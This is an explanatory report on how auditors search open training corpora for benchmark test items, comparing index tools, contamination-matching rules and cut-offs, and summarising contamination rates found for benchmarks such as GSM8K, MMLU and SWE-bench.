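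Infini-gram mini can probably handle a corpus of this size despite the timeout, since its developers had already indexed the larger DCLM-baseline. In Yoneda and colleagues' test, indexing 273 billion tokens took 22.2 hours, so the full corpus would have taken about 112 hours at the same rate. The developers' figures for DCLM-baseline imply about 121 hours for this much text. These estimates are fairly close, and the build would probably have finished with more time. Yoneda and colleagues mention a 72-hour limit for another tool, which would explain the timeout if it also applied here.

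SoftMatcha 2 is fast because it reads the disk only once per lookup. It stores every run of 12 tokens in sorted order and keeps a sparse selection of them in memory. Searching that selection identifies which block to read from disk. Queries can't be longer than 12 tokens, so auditors would have to split most test questions. The timing tests used short phrases, 70% of them with five tokens or fewer. Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, which takes longer to search with every added character, so it would probably fall further behind on longer strings from test items.

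### What counts as the same string

All three systems search text that someone has already extracted from web pages. A web page is an HTML file, which mixes the visible words with layout instructions, menus and scripts. Extraction programs differ in what they keep and where they put line breaks. *Infini-gram mini* uses Resiliparse for Common Crawl, as DCLM's developers did. If a model's developer used a different program, a test question might be one line in the model's training data and two lines in the public index, and an exact search across the break would fail. Mathematical formulas are especially easy to garble. An index of the developer's released text avoids this problem because the developer has already done the extraction.

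Tokenisation can also make a search for part of a word fail even when the letters are in the corpus, because a tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) may treat the same letters differently at the start of a word and in the middle. Llama 2's tokeniser, for example, splits "chocolate" into "ch", "oc" and "olate". Different models use different tokenisers, so the infini-gram team built three versions of its index for the Pile and RedPajama to match them. Infini-gram mini avoids these problems by indexing raw bytes, which lets a query start anywhere in a word.

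Both systems are sensitive to capital letters. Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for 400 phrases, and infini-gram found nothing for 12.3% of them. SoftMatcha 2's exact search, which ignores capitals, found nothing for 5.8%. So more than half of infini-gram's empty results were for phrases that are in the corpus but differ in their capitals or in how the tokeniser treats the start of a word. Searches for benchmark questions may miss fewer matches, since people who copy a question usually keep its capitals.

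An auditor can convert the corpus to lower case and reduce repeated spaces to one before indexing it, then do the same to each query. Changing only the query would cause the search to miss more matches. The auditor can't change the text in someone else's finished index, which limits what a public search service can find.

### OLMoTrace, shards and disk speed

OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, takes a model's answer and searches the training data for passages that match parts of it. The version for OLMo 2 described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) covers 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

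OLMoTrace uses infini-gram's suffix array to find the longest match that starts at each token of the answer. Each match takes only one search, rather than a series of searches for longer and longer strings. Suppose the answer were "anab" and the corpus "banana". The string "anab" doesn't occur in the corpus, but in the sorted list of the corpus's suffixes it would fall between "ana" and "anana". At least one of the two neighbours always begins with the longest match, and here both begin with "ana". OLMoTrace then discards matches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made of rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

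Search speed depends mostly on the disks, because the indexes are too large to keep in memory. Yoneda and colleagues say a disk read is about 1,000 times slower than a memory read. Building a suffix array, however, requires the text to be in memory, so developers split a large corpus into shards and index each one separately. Every search then has to cover every shard. OLMoTrace has 12 shards and makes about 40 comparisons per token in each. Each comparison reads once from the suffix array and once from the text, for a total of about 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 disk reads per token. The disks can handle 80,000 reads a second, so checking a 100-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds. In tests on 98 conversations, answers averaged 458 tokens and searches took an average of 4.46 seconds.

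Infini-gram normally fetches data it is likely to need next, which makes a single search about five times faster. OLMoTrace turns this off because it runs so many searches at once that the disks are already fully occupied, and fetching data that turns out not to be needed can slow the searches down.

OLMoTrace can show whether a model's answer repeats training text, but a match doesn't show that the model got its answer from that text. In one example, an OLMo model solves a problem from AIME 2024, and the tool finds one of its calculation steps word for word in the post-training data. The step calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which comes up in many problems, so the match is weak evidence that this problem was in the data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer.

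Small edits also break up the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how highly each tool ranks the true source. Each new name split the snippet into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

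### Who runs the search services

Building an index mainly takes a single round of computing, but the index then needs storage for as long as it stays online. OLMoTrace needs 40 terabytes of fast disk, and Ai2 runs two copies of the server so that the service stays available. Heavy use can also crash a server, as Liu says happened to infini-gram's when large numbers of queries filled its memory.

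Most of the public services come from researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2. Infini-gram covers Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. Infini-gram mini covers the Pile, DCLM-baseline and Common Crawl's snapshots from January to July 2025, and has a public bulletin of contamination rates. Both have web pages on Hugging Face, and OLMoTrace is part of Ai2's public chat site. By October 2025, infini-gram had answered more than 800 million automated queries, and more than 5,000 people had used OLMoTrace. The English corpus in SoftMatcha 2's online demonstration has about 100 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as the one used in the timing tests. Repeating WIMBD's searches requires a cluster of Elasticsearch servers, which Liu considers too expensive for the largest corpora.

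An auditor who uses one of these services relies on its operator's choice of corpus version, text extraction and tokeniser. OLMoTrace's operator also developed the OLMo models. Because the OLMo data and the core of the search software are public, an outsider can build a separate index to check the results.

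## How much matching text makes a test item contaminated?

An auditor needs a matching rule as well as an index to decide whether a test item is contaminated. The rule specifies which strings to search for and how many must match. Developers have used many different rules, and the same benchmark can look clean under one and heavily contaminated under another.

Suppose a benchmark includes this invented arithmetic problem: "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 of them before noon. How many rolls are left?" The problem has 21 words, and the answer is 73. If the corpus contains a near-duplicate with "sold" instead of "sells", a model trained on that text has seen the problem, so an auditor would want to find the near-duplicate.

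A text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so this problem has nine 13-grams and 14 8-grams. "Sells" is the 11th word and appears in every 13-gram, so the change breaks all nine, whereas changing the last word of the problem would break only one. Six of the 8-grams survive, three before the changed word and three after it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) warns that small differences can make n-gram searches miss a copy.

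### The main rules

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used the simplest rule. An item was dirty if it shared even one N-gram with any training document:

dirty if |G(item) ∩ G(corpus)| ≥ 1

Here G is the set of N-grams in a text, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For each benchmark, the developers chose N so that only 5% of the items were shorter than N words, but they kept N between 8 and 13 for ordinary language tasks. They accepted that the rule would flag many harmless matches because they wanted the unflagged items to be almost certainly clean.

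A single match becomes more likely as the corpus grows. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, used the same approach. It counted 962 of 1,000 items as dirty in one part of ANLI, a test of logical inference, whereas the GPT-3 paper counted 200 of 1,000. The papers used different portions of the benchmark, so corpus size may not explain the whole difference.

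For GPT-4, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols and drew three random 50-character strings from each test item. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) counts an item as contaminated if any of the three strings matches the training data. The strings cover at most 150 characters, so whether a long item is flagged depends partly on which strings were drawn.

Other rules measure how much of an item matches. GPT-2's developers reported the percentage of a whole benchmark's 8-grams that occurred in the training data, as Ravaut and colleagues note, which gives no verdict on individual items. Google's PaLM team did judge each item, and counted it as contaminated if 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* uses 50-character strings, starting a new one at each word:

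η = (strings that occur at least once) / (all strings searched)

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. Yoneda and colleagues adapted this method to strings of 10 tokens.

The 20% and 80% cut-offs come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of models, which applied them to a different score:

score = (tokens inside matching runs) / (all tokens in the item)

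A matching run must be longer than 10 tokens. To allow for differences in formatting, it may contain up to four mismatched tokens, but not among the first 10 or at the end.

Adding up matches creates a new problem, because they may come from many unrelated pages, none of which contains the whole item. Llama 2's developers dealt with this by repeating their analysis with minimum runs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, proposed counting only the longest single match:

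score = (tokens in the longest matching run) / (all tokens in the item)

### The baker problem under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to three possible corpora. One contains an exact copy of the problem, and another contains the copy with "sold". The third doesn't contain the problem, but three unrelated pages each have eight consecutive words from it: "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls", "each and sells 95 of them before noon" and "them before noon. How many rolls are left?" For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

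| Rule | Exact copy | Copy with "sold" | Pieces on three pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | Dirty | Clean | Clean |
| Any of three 50-character strings (GPT-4) | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Share of 50-character strings (infini-gram mini) | 11 of 11 (100%) | 0 of 11 (0%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |
| Share of tokens in long runs, with skips (Llama 2) | 100% | At least 95% | 0% |
| Share of 8-grams (PaLM) | 14 of 14 (100%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
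| Share of words inside any matching 8-gram | 21 of 21 (100%) | 20 of 21 (95%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Longest match of at least 8 words | 21 of 21 (100%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |

The rules agree only on the exact copy. Both character-based rules miss the near-duplicate completely because every 50-character string in the problem includes at least part of the changed word, "sells". Llama 2's rule flags it, but only because exactly 10 matching words come before the change. If the change were one word earlier, at "and", the rule would match only the 11 words after it and the score would fall to 52%.

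Counting every word inside a matching 8-gram gives the scattered pieces a higher score than the near-duplicate, when they should score lower. The share of 8-grams that match and the length of the longest match both rank the near-duplicate higher, but they score it below 50%, so a cut-off of 80% would miss it under either rule.

There is no obviously correct cut-off. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM-baseline, applied Llama 2's cut-offs to that corpus and warned that a 20% cut-off might produce many false positives, while an 80% cut-off might miss contaminated items. For some benchmarks, the measured contamination rate depends heavily on this choice. *Infini-gram mini* searched DCLM-baseline for 1,000 items from HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. None reached 80%, but 341 fell between 20% and 80%, so the contamination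 rate is 34% with the lower cut-off and 0% with the higher one.

### Matches that don't give the item away

Very short questions can match by accident, as the one about buying vegetables did. The GPT-4 rule can produce such matches because it searches for the whole item when the item has fewer than 50 characters. *Infini-gram mini* used a language model to compare each dirty item with a matching page, and classed 1% to 3% of these items as false positives, depending on the corpus. This low rate applies only to items that had already met the strict 80% cut-off.

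Cleaning up the text before a search can also create matches. One of GPT-3's tests asked the model to remove stray symbols from a word. The matching rule ignored symbols, so it marked 8,565 of the 10,000 items as dirty.

One way to allow for length is to base n on the lengths of the test items. *Latxa* (2024), a report on a Basque language model, tested values of n based on the quartiles of item length in each benchmark, and left out items shorter than n. Contamination usually fell to nearly zero when n was above the first quartile. The developers also inspected matches from public-service exams, which are full of references to laws, plans and government offices, and found no sign that the answers had leaked.

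Stock phrases are harder to exclude automatically. When GPT-3's developers removed benchmark text from the training data, they ignored any 13-gram that matched more than 10 documents, because most of these were well-known phrases or legal boilerplate. But this rule would also leave a test question in the training data if people had copied it onto 11 websites.

Mathematics problems often share a template. Yoneda and colleagues give the example of a question that begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11". A worksheet might contain the baker problem with different numbers and still share the nine words "of them before noon. How many rolls are left?" with the test item, for a longest-match score of 43%. Training on that worksheet could teach a model how to solve the problem, but not the answer. The "sold" copy, which has the same answer as the test item, scores only slightly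 higher, at 48%.

Reading-comprehension tests produce the most misleading matches. GPT-3's rule marked more than 90% of the items in QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every match the developers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers.

### Searching the question, the answer or both

The baker problem's answer, "73", occurs on so many pages that searching for it alone would be useless. Longer answer options can also be misleading. "It cannot be determined from the information given" has eight words and exactly 50 characters, so it can trigger an 8-gram or 50-character rule by itself. If an auditor includes the options in the search, every item with that option could match an unrelated exam paper.

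*Infini-gram mini* therefore searches only for the question, or for the passage in reading-comprehension tests. This matches more distinctive text, but doesn't show whether the answer is on the page. Depending on the corpus, 11% to 30% of dirty items had a matching question without the correct answer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also ignored answers, and sometimes answer options, which it acknowledges may have added false positives.

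An auditor can instead join the correct answer to the question and search for the combined text, as Singh and colleagues did for multiple-choice tests. But a long question can push the score over the cut-off even if the answer is missing. And if a web page lists the options followed by "Ans: A", the page contains the answer but the combined text doesn't match. A safer method is to search for the question and then read the page for the answer. For reading-comprehension tests, *Latxa* doesn't count an item as contaminated if only its passage appears in the training data.

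### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

Nobody has an agreed list of contaminated items against which to test these rules. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, instead checked whether models did unusually well on the items that each rule marked. Their measure is the estimated performance gain:

estimated performance gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on clean items

*Llama 2* reports that its 70B model scored 80.0% on the 7,391 HellaSwag items with less than 20% contamination and 89.5% on the other 2,651. Its score on the whole benchmark was 82.5%, a gain of just 2.5 points over the less contaminated items, because the other items make up about a quarter of the benchmark.

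Singh and colleagues compared four rules: the share of n-grams, the share of tokens inside matching n-grams, the same share with skipped tokens allowed, and the longest match. They tested these on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Four were from Meta's first Llama family and three were Pythia models, trained on the Pile. For each model and benchmark, they tried a range of cut-offs and chose the one with the highest z-score:

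z = estimated performance gain / (σ / √N)

σ is the standard deviation of scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. Dividing by σ / √N reduces the weight of gains that could easily be due to chance. The table shows how often each rule found a statistically significant gain with 8-token matches and no skips, the settings that worked best.

| Rule | All 91 model-benchmark pairs | MMLU (7 models) | GSM8K (7 models) |
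|---|---|---|---|
| Share of n-grams | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of tokens | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of tokens, extended matches | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Longest match | 54 | 7 | 4 |

The longest-match rule was also the only one that showed a significant gain on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. This is probably because it ignores scattered pieces of matching text and gives little weight to phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of", which can occur in many unrelated texts.

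Short n-grams worked best because longer ones missed items on which the models had an advantage. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had a match in the Llama training data at eight tokens, but only 33.8% did at 10. The 65B model also did unusually well on the items that matched at eight tokens but not at 10. Requiring a string to occur at least five times in the corpus also excluded items with a measurable gain, so Singh and colleagues recommend counting strings that occur even once.

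Allowing skipped tokens made almost no difference to how items ranked, as rankings with no skips and with five skips correlated at 0.978 or higher. The baker problem illustrates one possible reason. With a minimum match of eight words, the 10 words on either side of "sold" already match without a skip. Singh and colleagues also point out that the allowance covers replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones.

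The best cut-offs were often very low. For GSM8K, a longest match covering 10% to 12% of an item was enough to count it as contaminated. One such item asks about "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the closest training text has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved the problem. Singh and colleagues think such a specific match is unlikely to be a false positive. But the different number of cars would change the answer, and larger models are generally better at arithmetic, so this example is weak evidence of contamination.

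A more general objection is that items marked as contaminated may simply be easier. GPT-3 scored 36.5 on all of DROP and 29.5 on the clean items, even though the inspected matches contained only passages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* attributes the lower score to the clean items, which were unusual and made up only 7% of the test. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller than GPT-3 showed a similar drop on clean items despite having much less capacity to memorise, so the developers suspected that items copied from the web were easier.

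Singh and colleagues recognise that their evidence is only correlational, and that if the rules being compared are unsuitable, the comparison could favour one that picks out easy items. Choosing the cut-off with the highest z-score also makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

The method can also fail when a corpus is large and the matches are short. Meta used a similar approach for Llama 3, with 8-token matches and cut-offs chosen by estimated gain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that so many items in HumanEval, MBPP and MMLU matched that the developers couldn't estimate a gain.

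### Why two studies disagree about the Pile

*Infini-gram mini* found no dirty items on the Pile among HumanEval's 164 problems or a sample of 1,000 HellaSwag items. Singh and colleagues list both among six benchmarks with substantial contamination on the same corpus. In four of the six, their preferred rules marked around half of the items or more. The methods differ in almost every respect:

| | Infini-gram mini, both benchmarks | Singh and colleagues, HumanEval | Singh and colleagues, HellaSwag |
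|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest match | 50 characters | 8 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Score | Share of strings found | Longest match | Share of tokens in matches |
| Cut-off | 80% | 10–12% | 17–20% |
| Text searched | Question or context | Problem | Context and correct ending |
| Capitals and punctuation | Must match | Must match | Ignored |

The cut-off alone explains little of the disagreement. Lowering infini-gram mini's cut-off to 20% would count only one more HumanEval problem and 27 more HellaSwag items as dirty. Sampling error doesn't explain it either, because if none of 1,000 sampled items are dirty, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%.

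Short matches combined with low cut-offs probably matter most. Eight tokens are about 32 characters of English. A 100-token HumanEval problem counts as contaminated if 10 to 12 consecutive tokens match, which is about the length of a function's opening line. A HellaSwag item of the same length counts as contaminated if three separate eight-token phrases match, even if they come from three unrelated pages. Infini-gram mini would find no match in either case if the surrounding text were different.

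Including the correct ending probably adds to the difference on HellaSwag. Models take this test by comparing the probabilities of the possible endings, so a familiar phrase in the correct one can help even if the model never saw the test item. Singh and colleagues found that matches in the ending alone were especially useful for identifying items on which models did well. They question whether such matches should count as contamination.

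The two results are therefore compatible. Infini-gram mini found that the Pile contains few, if any, nearly complete exact copies of these questions, though it could have missed copies with different formatting or small edits. Singh and colleagues found that many items share short phrases with the Pile and that the Pythia models tend to do better on them. For HumanEval, that advantage is uncertain, because the average z-score across the seven models was 2.6 after choosing the best cut-offs, only slightly above the common significance threshold of 2. Neither study shows that the Pile contains the answers to a large share of either benchmark.

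## What have searches of open corpora found?

Outsiders have found that most benchmarks are absent or nearly absent from open corpora, while a few are present in large part or in full. Rates from different audits are hard to compare because the audits use different matching rules and don't all measure the same thing. Outside auditors usually report the share of a benchmark's items that occur in the corpus, while developers who clean their own data often report the share of training documents that match a benchmark. If a corpus of a billion documents contained one copy of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, each in its own document, the rate would be 100% by the auditors' measure and about 0.0001% by the developers'.

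### Audits from 2021 to 2024

An early audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Jesse Dodge and colleagues, 2021), searched C4 for exact matches to benchmark text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For tests that ask a model to write something, such as a summary, it found between 2% and 25% of the reference answers. One-sentence answers matched more often than long ones. For GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the audit searched only for the inputs and found between about 2% and more than 50% of them. These matches don't show that C4 also contained the correct answers.

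*What's In My Big Data?* studied ten corpora but searched for benchmarks in only four: the Pile, C4, RedPajama and OSCAR, another collection of web text. It covered 82 test sets whose items have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences to compare. An item counted as contaminated if all its parts appeared in the same document, even if they were far apart or the answer was missing. The share of items copied exactly and in full can therefore be no higher than the reported rates.

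Fifteen of the 82 test sets had at least 5% of their items in at least one corpus. RedPajama had the highest rates and contained more than half the items in eight of the 15. It contained every item of COPA, a test that asks for the cause or effect of an event. The paper describes the other 67 test sets as not appearing in the corpora, but this seems to mean that they stayed below 5%, since that was the cut-off for the 15.

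In 2024, CONDA, a workshop on data contamination, started a public database to collect scattered findings. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) summarises 566 entries from 23 contributors. Each entry gives the share of a benchmark found in a particular corpus or model, and any share above zero counts as contamination. The report lists 432 cases of contamination and 144 of no contamination, which add up to 576 rather than 566.

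Readers can use the database to check whether anyone has reported a problem with a benchmark, but not to estimate how common contamination is. Contributors chose what to submit and used different methods, so Sainz and colleagues warn that the entries are hardly comparable. Many entries may also come from the same few studies. The lists of affected benchmarks for C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama are nearly identical, and these are the four collections that *What's In My Big Data?* had searched.

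### Infini-gram mini's rates for 24 benchmarks

*Infini-gram mini* searched much larger corpora for items from 24 benchmarks and classed an item as dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character strings occurred in the corpus. The table gives the percentages of dirty items reported in the project's online bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. The months refer to Common Crawl's 2025 snapshots, which are unfiltered web text. The table omits LiveCodeBench (contest programming) and WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles), which had no dirty items in any of these corpora.

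| Benchmark | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Pile | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 16.2 |
| BigBenchHard (varied reasoning) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AGIEval (exams for people) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
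| GPQA | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 5.0 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.6 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| MGSM (multilingual GSM8K) | 5.6 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
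| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 11.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 31.7 |
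| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 14.6 | 30.2 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| CoQA (reading) | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.4 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.7 | 33.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 40.1 |

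In DCLM-baseline, seven of the 24 benchmarks have contamination rates above 15%, and another 15 have rates of 1% or below. The seven include MMLU and both ARC tests, which developers have used for years to compare models. The rates for SQuAD and CoQA cover only the reading passages.

Most rates are higher on DCLM-baseline than on the Pile or the January crawl. *Infini-gram mini* attributes the difference from the January crawl to DCLM-baseline's larger size and its selection of high-quality pages from a decade of crawls. Some rates are zero because the corpus is older than the benchmark. The text in DCLM-baseline ends in 2022, for example, so it can't contain an exam from 2024.

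The bulletin and the paper's main table differ on one number, GSM8K's rate on DCLM-baseline, which is 0.4% in the bulletin and 5.0% in the table. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the paper's detailed counts list four dirty items out of 1,000 and the paper describes GSM8K as very clean on this corpus. The 5.0% may be a copying error, since the table's next column, for the January crawl, has the same rate. The paper's text and table also differ slightly on other benchmarks, such as MMLU on DCLM-baseline (27.7% and 28.4%), but a new random sample of 1,000 questions could easily change a rate by that much.

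Low match rates are harder to interpret when only part of a corpus was searched. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four open corpora for 13-grams from 12 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their items in every sample. But C4 has about 365 million documents, and a million-document sample of a corpus that size would cover less than 0.3% of it and could miss most of the copies.

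### How often the answer appears with the question

To find out what the dirty items had matched, *Infini-gram mini* used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to sort the matches in three of the corpora into four types:

| Type of match | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
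| Question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text (false positive) | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The correct answer therefore appeared with the question in about 77% of dirty items on the Pile, 85% on DCLM-baseline and 64% in the January crawl. These shares may be slightly low, because GPT-4o mini was given only one passage per item, the rarest matching string plus 400 characters on either side. If the answer was further down the page, or on another page that had the question, the model would have classed it as missing. The columns add up to only 97% or 98%, and the paper doesn't explain the remainder.

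### Why GSM8K rose to 74.2% and fell again

GSM8K's dirty rate was 0.7% in the April crawl, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. Changes this large can happen because an item counts as dirty even if it occurs only once. A single file containing the whole test set can make most of the benchmark dirty, and the rate falls again if the next month's crawl doesn't include that file.

The detailed counts suggest that the May crawl included a nearly complete copy of the test, since 95% of the 1,000 questions searched matched at least in part. Of the 1,000, 742 were dirty and another 210 were suspicious, meaning that 20% to 80% of their strings matched. Differences in formatting could explain why some fell short of the 80% cut-off.

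MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems and their translations, supports this explanation. Its rate in May was 72.8%, nearly the same as GSM8K's, which suggests that the search used the English versions and that both benchmarks matched the same source. In March, the search marked 89 of the 250 MGSM problems as dirty, but only 69 (6.9%) of the 1,000 sampled GSM8K problems. If those 89 were the only GSM8K problems in the March crawl, a random sample of 1,000 from the full test set would include about 67 of them, close to the 69 found. The March matches therefore probably came from a page with part of MGSM rather than a copy of all of GSM8K.

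Neither the paper nor the bulletin identifies the source of the May matches. The paper names the main source of the January matches, the Hugging Face dataset that pairs GSM8K questions with faulty solutions. That dataset or a similar one may also have caused the May increase, but the paper didn't sort the May matches by type, so we don't know whether they included correct answers. Anyone could investigate by searching the public index of the May crawl for a few GSM8K questions.

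These monthly changes make it hard to say whether contamination is getting worse. *Infini-gram mini* reports that newer benchmarks are gradually becoming contaminated, citing AIME 2024 and GPQA. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and its rate fell from 40% in May to 13.3% in June. GPQA's rate rose and fell between 0.7% and 2.7%. Combining crawls also combines the copies they contain, so a developer who pooled all six would have at least 74.2% of the GSM8K sample before any filtering.

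### Benchmarks for code

Code models learn mainly from repositories of source code, so web crawls are a poor place to look for programming benchmarks. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched the Python, Java and C/C++ files used to train StarCoder, an open code model, for items from 83 software benchmarks. The search meant comparing 1.7 trillion pairs of texts.

To make this feasible, they used MinHash, which reduces each text to a short fingerprint and compares in full only the texts whose fingerprints partly agree. It flagged a pair if at least 70% of the distinct two-token runs found in either text appeared in both. Two people then read each flagged pair, and a third settled disagreements. They counted code with renamed variables as a duplicate if the logic was the same. Only 1,950 of the 6,691 flagged pairs were duplicates, so an automatic count would have been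 far too high.

| Benchmark | Task | Items found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repairing short Python programs | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Recognising equivalent Java code | 508 of 912 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Repairing Python projects | 55 of 501 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing Python projects | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python programs | 3 of 164 | 1.8% |
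| MBPP | Writing short Python programs | 4 of 974 | 0.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (code generation) | Solving contest problems | 0 of 511 | 0% |

The average rate was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. The Python average depends heavily on QuixBugs, which has only 40 items but counts as much as any other benchmark. The average for the other 35 Python benchmarks is about 2%. The paper's entry for APPS, a set of programming problems, seems to contain an error. It lists 108 leaked items out of 10,000 but gives the rate as 10.8%, which would be correct for 1,000 items.

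Zhou and colleagues attribute the high rates to three causes: benchmark files in the training data, benchmarks built from the same repositories as the corpus, and problems taken from coding sites such as LeetCode. SWE-bench and StarCoder's training data both come from GitHub projects, which helps explain why they found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the latter, while *Infini-gram mini* found at most 0.2% of the same 500 tasks in any crawl.

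### Post-training data and other languages

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, but they often consist of exercises that look like test items. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) found 564 of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, in one instruction dataset, Open-Platypus. The paper also traces a chain of reuse from Open-Platypus through OpenHermes-2.5 and WebInstructSub to DeepMath-103K and then ScaleDiff-Math, but the chain doesn't show how many TheoremQA questions remained in ScaleDiff-Math.

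*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) searched 16 open collections of mathematics problems used for reinforcement learning, including DeepMath-103K and two of Ai2's Dolci sets. It looked for 1,949 items from six benchmarks, among them GSM8K, MATH-500 and three years of AIME. Exact matching flagged 82 of the nearly 1.7 million training problems, and adding a measure of shared wording raised this to 1,021. A method that also used a language model's verdicts on similar problems flagged 1,314.

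Two reviewers then checked a sample of possible matches without knowing which methods had flagged them. In three collections that Xin had set aside for testing, exact matching found 7% of the contamination the reviewers confirmed. The sample included only matches that at least one method had flagged, so exact matching's recall for the full collections could be lower.

Developers' own searches have found benchmark text in a similarly small share of training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models, checked the models' training documents for runs of eight words from 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data contained a match. But the developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so items from the other 190 may remain in the training data.

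Outside audits have mostly covered English benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues included small sets of programming questions in Spanish, Japanese and Russian, and found one of the 345 Russian questions and none of the Spanish or Japanese ones. Developers' figures for multilingual data vary widely. *Apertus 1.5* reports removing 17.41% of one multilingual instruction dataset (60,367 examples) for matching evaluation benchmarks, and 0.02% of another. It reports removing nothing from the Swiss German, Romansh and African-language sets, but few benchmarks may exist in those languages.

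### The ZebraLogic leak

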